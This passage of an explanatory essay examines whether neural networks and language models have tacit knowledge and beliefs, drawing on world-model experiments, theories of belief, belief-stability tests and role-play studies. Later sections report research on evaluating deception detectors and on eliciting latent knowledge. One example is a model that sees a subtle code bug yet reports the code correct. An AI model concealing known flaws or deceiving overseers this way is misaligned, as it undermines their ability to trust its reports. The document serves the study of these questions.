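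By Davies's test, this is good evidence that Haiku tacitly knows that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, but not that it tacitly knows the rule of carrying or a single rule for addition. The researchers' methods trace only part of what the model computes, so it could also add in other ways. Whether we say that the model "knows how to add" depends on whether we mean that it has the ability, which it clearly does, or that one state is responsible for all of its addition.

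### Directions without a map

A network can also do a task very well without the knowledge that people would use for it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which players take turns dropping discs into any of seven columns that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

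Their main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and trained language-model-style networks on lists of turns. Each list gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, it produced a shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe could also recover the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

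Vafa and colleagues then compared the continuations the network allowed after two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The possible continuations from there don't depend on how the driver arrived, so a network with an accurate map should allow the same ones after both routes. The researchers also tested whether the network could tell positions apart by their possible continuations, and what happened when they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one.

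| Test | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random routes | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same place | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Finds the continuations that tell two places apart | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Route is valid with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Route is valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

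The test with two routes to the same place is close to Davies's. If one internal state stood for "at this corner, going to that one" and caused whatever the network did next, the route taken to the corner would make no difference. A score of 0.10 is strong evidence that the network trained on shortest routes usually has no such state. A probe can still find the current location, so the information is present, but the network doesn't use it consistently.

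The test for telling places apart is a less fair measure of this network, because it counts every legal continuation, including long detours, and a perfect predictor of shortest routes would rule most of those out. But this objection doesn't apply to the network's other scores, since the shortest way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on the route so far, and a driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn.

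The training data may explain how the network did so well without a map. There are about 21 million combinations of a current intersection and a destination, and the training routes contained 120 million tokens, most of them turns. The training data therefore had an average of about five examples of what to do next for each combination, although some combinations must have been far more common than others. Many of the individual steps in the test routes were already in the training data, even though the complete routes were not.

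The network trained on 91 million random routes is a harder case. It hardly ever failed when the detours were moderate, and it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips. It seems to have learned most of the map and some false streets, much like a person who knows a city badly.

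Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4, now an old model, solved all their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats, but scored only 0.21 when they tested whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions in new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

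Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law.

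The comparison is not quite even, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, which is in the force formula. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so it is hard to infer from a list of positions. This can't explain the whole result, since the direction of the force depends only on where the planet and the sun are.

In the simulation, the planets did not pull on one another, so each one followed an ellipse. A network that tacitly knew something like Kepler's rules would therefore predict their positions perfectly, and it would not need to contain anything that corresponds to gravity.

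### Knowledge of something else

Vafa and colleagues also used the game Othello to look for what their networks had learned instead. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that had reached the same position. A network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 out of 1 if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 0.71 if it had not. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to group games by position.

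Networks trained to output the whole board often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently the same as those on the true one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. Consistent with this, they were more likely to give two different positions the same label if both allowed the same moves.

In a simpler task from the same paper, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, but at positions 2, 3 and 4 it can make any of the three choices. A network that only has to predict the next move can treat those three positions alike. It would then have tacit knowledge of whether the agent is at an end of the line, but the researcher would get a poor answer when testing it for the agent's exact position.

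Davies's test is for tacit knowledge of a particular rule. Failing it for the street map or for Newton's law shows that the network lacks tacit knowledge of that map or law, but the network may still tacitly know other rules. A rule's fit with the network's behaviour isn't enough to show this, because some list of rules will fit any behaviour. To show that the orbit network tacitly knows Kepler's rules, one would have to find a state in it that causes the predictions those rules describe. Vafa and colleagues did not look for such a state. They suggest that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different kinds of case.

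Each rule of thumb could pass the test on its own. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 passes it for a narrow rule, and the circles in Nanda's network pass it for every sum the network can receive. A link that handles a single input causes every transition its "rule" describes, but only because the rule describes just one. Tacit knowledge therefore comes in degrees of generality, and it becomes hard to distinguish from memorising as the number of cases each cause handles approaches one.

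These results are compatible with the experiments in which changing an Othello network's activations for a single square changed its predicted moves accordingly. Those experiments show what the network uses for the task it has already learned, whereas further training alters the weights and shows what the network can easily learn next. A network could use the state of the board to predict moves and still not rely on it when it has to learn arbitrary labels from a few examples.

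### Barking dogs and flying sparrows

Davies's test shows how widely a piece of tacit knowledge applies, but not what sort of knowledge it is. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021) distinguishes two kinds of transition between representations. One kind, which Shea calls content-specific computation, depends on what the representations are about. For example, someone might go straight from thinking that Fido is a dog to thinking that Fido barks. This step is a good one only because dogs happen to bark, and it doesn't help with conclusions about parrots.

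Someone else might reason that all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies. This step would be just as good with robins in place of sparrows, and Shea calls it non-content-specific. A step can be non-content-specific without using variables such as x, since this reasoning is about a particular bird throughout.

Something different is tacit in each step. The person who reasons about sparrows has an explicit premise that sparrows fly. Only the ability to draw the conclusion from the premises is tacit, and Lewis Carroll's tortoise lacked that ability. The person who goes straight from "dog" to "barks" needs no premise that dogs bark, because that information is built into the step. If dogs stopped barking, the step would start to produce false conclusions, whereas the reasoning about sparrows would remain valid even if sparrows stopped flying.

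Shea thinks that the transitions between layers of a basic deep network are often content-specific. In an image classifier, different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, with no common principle covering them. The trained weights store a great deal of information about the world in this way, for example that inputs in a certain range usually show a dog. Shea calls this information implicit, but it corresponds to what Dennett calls tacit, because it consists in a disposition to go from one representation to another.

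Whether a transition is content-specific is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the level of description. The units compute their weighted sums, and the computer runs the network, in the same way whatever the input is about. Shea's claim concerns the patterns of activation that represent things, but even at that level, networks can learn non-content-specific steps. Shea cites evidence that some parts of language models specialise in fairly general operations, such as keeping track of which words refer to the same thing.

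The examples in this section include both content-specific links and a general procedure. Going from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" is content-specific, and so is going from snow to "wolf" in the classifier that learned from misleading photographs. The network that adds modulo 113 started with content-specific links for the sums it had memorised and ended with a procedure that treats all numbers alike. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 is specific to those digits, although the model applies it to years and minutes as well as sums. In the content-specific cases, the weights tacitly carry information about towers, wolves or digits. In the general procedure, the weights carry know-how, and the activations carry the information about which numbers to add.

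Shea also points out that information stored in a disposition can be used only by producing the representations that the disposition connects. This helps to explain the results on orbits. A network whose knowledge of orbits consists in going from past positions to future ones can use that knowledge to predict positions but not to work out forces, just as a cyclist can't work out the laws of balance from knowing how to ride. We should therefore expect tacit knowledge to fail to transfer. The force experiment is stronger evidence against the network explicitly representing masses and forces than against it tacitly knowing how planets move.

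## Behaviour and the attribution of beliefs

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a giraffe could stand up inside a family car. Nothing like this question appeared in its training text, but the model correctly answers that the giraffe is too tall. We would naturally say that the model believes giraffes are taller than cars, and that it believed this before anyone asked. Whether that is right depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about how much of a belief has to be inside the believer.

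Having a belief takes more than having a representation. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a dictionary carries information about the world but doesn't believe any of it, and that even a mind with beliefs has representations that aren't beliefs. Someone who imagines a giraffe in a car represents it without believing that it is there. To believe something is, roughly, to take it as true and rely on it in reasoning and action. So a network could have an activation that represents a chest as empty without believing anything about the chest.

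### Four theories of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think or feel in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish a narrow and a wide form of this view. The narrow form counts only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people believe a claim if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that claim and their other beliefs were true.

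One correct answer is weak evidence of such a disposition. But if the model also tells a zoo to hire a tall trailer for a giraffe, and objects when a news report puts a giraffe in the back seat of a taxi, it acts as if giraffes are taller than cars. Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire, so we would also have to say that the model wants something, such as to give useful answers. If we accept that, the model had the belief before anyone asked, because it already had the dispositions.

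The wide form also counts dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised when a giraffe steps out of a hatchback. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends this form, treats a being with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline believer. A model that is not conscious could therefore be a borderline believer at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know they had beliefs while doubting they were conscious.

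According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Even a thermometer might count as having beliefs by this standard, so Dennett adds that the stance must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A language model asked how tall giraffes are seems to meet this requirement, because anyone could predict its answer by supposing that it knows their height, while nobody could do so by working through its billions of weights.

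Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal representation with the right content and the right effects, so they treat behaviour only as evidence of belief. The model might have a lasting state with the content "giraffes are taller than cars", or it might have information about the two heights and compare them only when someone asks. In the second case, it would not have the belief until it was asked.

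Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is currently active, and dispositional when a person has it without thinking about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses this distinction to answer an argument that believers must be able to revise their beliefs when they meet strong counter-evidence. A model's weights don't change in use, so it may be unable to revise any beliefs that come from them. But it can change its answer within a conversation when a user gives it evidence, so it might have occurrent beliefs even if it has no dispositional ones.

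| Theory | What the belief requires | Did a non-conscious model believe it before anyone asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to behave and think in the right ways | Yes, if it also has suitable desires |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, plus dispositions to have experiences | It was a borderline case at best |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes good sense in terms of beliefs and desires | Yes |
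| Representationalism | An internal vehicle with the right content and effects | Only if it already had the vehicle |

Narrow dispositionalists and interpretationists can therefore attribute a tacit belief to the model without looking inside it. But "tacit" then means only that the model has never stated the belief, not that its structure contains know-how in Dennett's sense. The programmer who said a chess program thought it should get its queen out early was taking the intentional stance in the same way.

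### Agents that keep written memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on almost all the theories they consider, *language agents* can have beliefs and desires. These systems combine a language model with files in which they record observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It visited every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. These conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party, so interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists have good reason to attribute the goal to the agent.

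Representationalists can point to the agent's files. Jerry Fodor required that beliefs and desires have content, have causal powers, and largely behave as everyday psychology leads us to expect. The sentences in the files have content and affect the agent's behaviour, which we can predict by reading them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, which is English. They acknowledge that some theories are less favourable, including wide dispositionalism and psychofunctionalism. Psychofunctionalism defines mental states by the roles they play in the science of human psychology, and a language agent may be too unlike a human to have states with those roles.

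The argument works better for stated beliefs than for tacit ones. A sentence in a file is about as explicit as a representation can be, and the argument doesn't show that an agent has beliefs about giraffes if its files don't mention them. One might also object that the sentences get their meaning only from English speakers. The agent's tacit know-how lies in the language model, which has to read the files and select actions. For beliefs that nobody has written down, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have to rely on the theories that don't require a vehicle.

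### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Interpretationism depends on how well beliefs predict behaviour, and researchers can measure this. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. If a model acts on a belief, they reasoned, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 answers. They assumed that a model becomes more likely to decide "yes" as z rises:

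log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z), where b is positive

Each type of decision has its own a and b. Some decisions are the same choice in different words. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above one third. In another, missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, the model can risk one point to win two. A player who thinks there is a 40% chance of winning should take this bet, because it gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. At 30%, it loses 0.1 points.

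For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer z from the probabilities and use it to predict the decisions, or the other way round. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also worked well for wordings and settings not used to fit the equation. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed more confidence to act when the choice was presented as a bet.

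Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold would perform the task perfectly. An interpretationist can reply, as Dennett does about the thermometer, that we can explain the spreadsheet better by citing its formula than by attributing beliefs to it. But then a language model might stop having beliefs if researchers found an equally good formula for it, and it seems odd for belief to depend on such a discovery.

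The experiment also raises the question of who has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation rather than to the model. If only these entities have beliefs, then nothing in the system believes that giraffes are taller than cars before a conversation begins, and the weights only dispose each new entity to believe it.

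### Answers that shift

People who believe that giraffes are taller than cars usually say so however the question is worded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that language models often answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded with the same meaning. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models that they would be scored by their squared error typically changed the answers by about 12 points, from 7 for one version of GPT to 22 for a Llama model.

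A model can also be inconsistent in ways its answers don't reveal. For example, if it says it has thought of an animal and then answers yes-or-no questions about it, it could switch from a lion to a tiger halfway through without contradicting itself. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes checking a model's visible answers for contradictions and separately tracking which of several candidates it favours at each turn. If the favourite changes twice in ten turns, the "drift rate" is 0.2.

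In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of claims such as 2 + 2 = 4 without giving evidence against those claims. Some of their arguments appealed to friendship, and others to general doubts about whether a model can know anything. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. All of the models eventually gave up claims they had defended, either by endorsing a falsehood or by suspending judgement, although some of the newer ones held out longer.

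Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not hold these claims as core beliefs, which are commitments that a believer keeps even when they can't answer an objection. This doesn't show that the models had no beliefs, since people change many of their beliefs easily. The test was also strict, because a model counted as giving in if it did so in even one of five runs. The researchers did not test people with the same conversations, and a person might say that the Earth is flat just to please a friend.

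In fact, some of the instability follows a pattern. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but has not ruled out that it is in Sweden. It may be just as confident that Paris is in France, but its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

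γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P given x) stays above the threshold for belief

If there are 200 such statements and P stays above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability is 0.75. Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes on the activations of 12 models, then challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs held with similar confidence, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This suggests that some shifts in a model's answers reflect relations among its internal states, though the researchers can't rule out that the pattern comes partly from the statements they chose or from the probes.

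When a model's answers change with the wording of a question, a dispositionalist can say that the model partly believes something, because it has only some of the relevant dispositions. An interpretationist can say that attributing the belief predicts only some of the model's behaviour. Few rewordings are likely to affect the answer about the giraffe, so this objection gives little reason to doubt that the model has that belief.

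### Playing a role

A model may also say something because it suits a character it is playing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this makes deception detectors hard to test. Researchers need examples in which a model is definitely trying to make someone believe something false, so they need to know what the model believes and wants.

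In one existing test, the model is told that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, contradicting the facts it had been given. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was really in that situation. If it didn't, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

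In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. It was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the more fanciful roles. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honest when it said it was Qwen.

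We can often work out what an agent believes if we know what it wants and what it does. We can guess that an animal wants to eat or escape, so we can infer some of its beliefs from its actions. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In an ordinary conversation, it also does little except produce text, so we can't compare its words with its other actions. Agents that write code or use tools provide better evidence because their actions can conflict with what they say.

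Role-play makes any single answer unreliable evidence of belief, but it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. A model asked for a children's story about a giraffe that drives a hatchback will write one. If it still answers outside the story that giraffes can't drive, we have no reason to think that writing the story changed any belief it has. A sceptic might object that the helpful assistant is just another character. However, an actor playing a zoologist can answer new questions about giraffes correctly only if they have the information. The sceptic can still deny that the model believes what the character says, but must accept that something in the model supplies the right answers.

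### Should we call it belief?

*Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes competence at tasks from agency, and proposes keeping words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. It accepts that models can use information appropriately in many tasks, but says they lack the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. On this approach, we should say that the model reliably answers questions about the sizes of animals. We should say that it believes something only after specifying what role a state must play to be a belief and checking that the model has such a state.

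A functionalist can reply that playing such a role is all there is to being a belief. If so, once we have specified the role and found something in the model that plays it, it makes no sense to ask whether the model *really* believes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the weaker claim that if a model meets the conditions of a plausible, undemanding account of belief, we may legitimately attribute beliefs to it, provided we make clear that we are using the word in that sense. The paper doesn't insist that any such account is true.

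Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines a quasi-belief just as interpretationists define a belief, but he offers this only as the definition of a new term, not as a theory of belief. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can therefore accept that they have quasi-beliefs. The two sides still disagree about whether a state could play the whole role of a belief without being one. Observing more behaviour won't settle this, because both sides expect the model to behave the same way.

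### What behaviour leaves open

Two systems can also give the same answers but produce them differently, as when one calculator looks up sums in a table and another uses an adding circuit. Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If behaviour were enough for belief, this machine would believe that giraffes are taller than cars. That is hard to accept, which is a reason to add a requirement about how a believer produces its behaviour. No actual language model is such a table. Smith and colleagues note that storing every possible output of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

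Smith and colleagues also describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could predict its play by assuming that it likes these attacks. But the program may choose each one through a separate search, with no state that stands for discovered attacks in general. The program would then lack the single cause that Davies requires for tacit knowledge of a rule, even though an interpretationist might attribute a belief or desire to it.

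Sometimes two systems would behave differently only in cases nobody has tested. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, discuss a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with human engineers marking its answers. Suppose the engineers make no mistakes during training. An honest model reports what it believes about the code, while another kind of model reports what the engineers would conclude. Their answers are the same until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineers to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can't guarantee an honest model if it depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another. The other model might recognise the subtle bug and still report that the code is correct. It would then have a belief that it never states, which the engineers could not discover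 by marking its answers.
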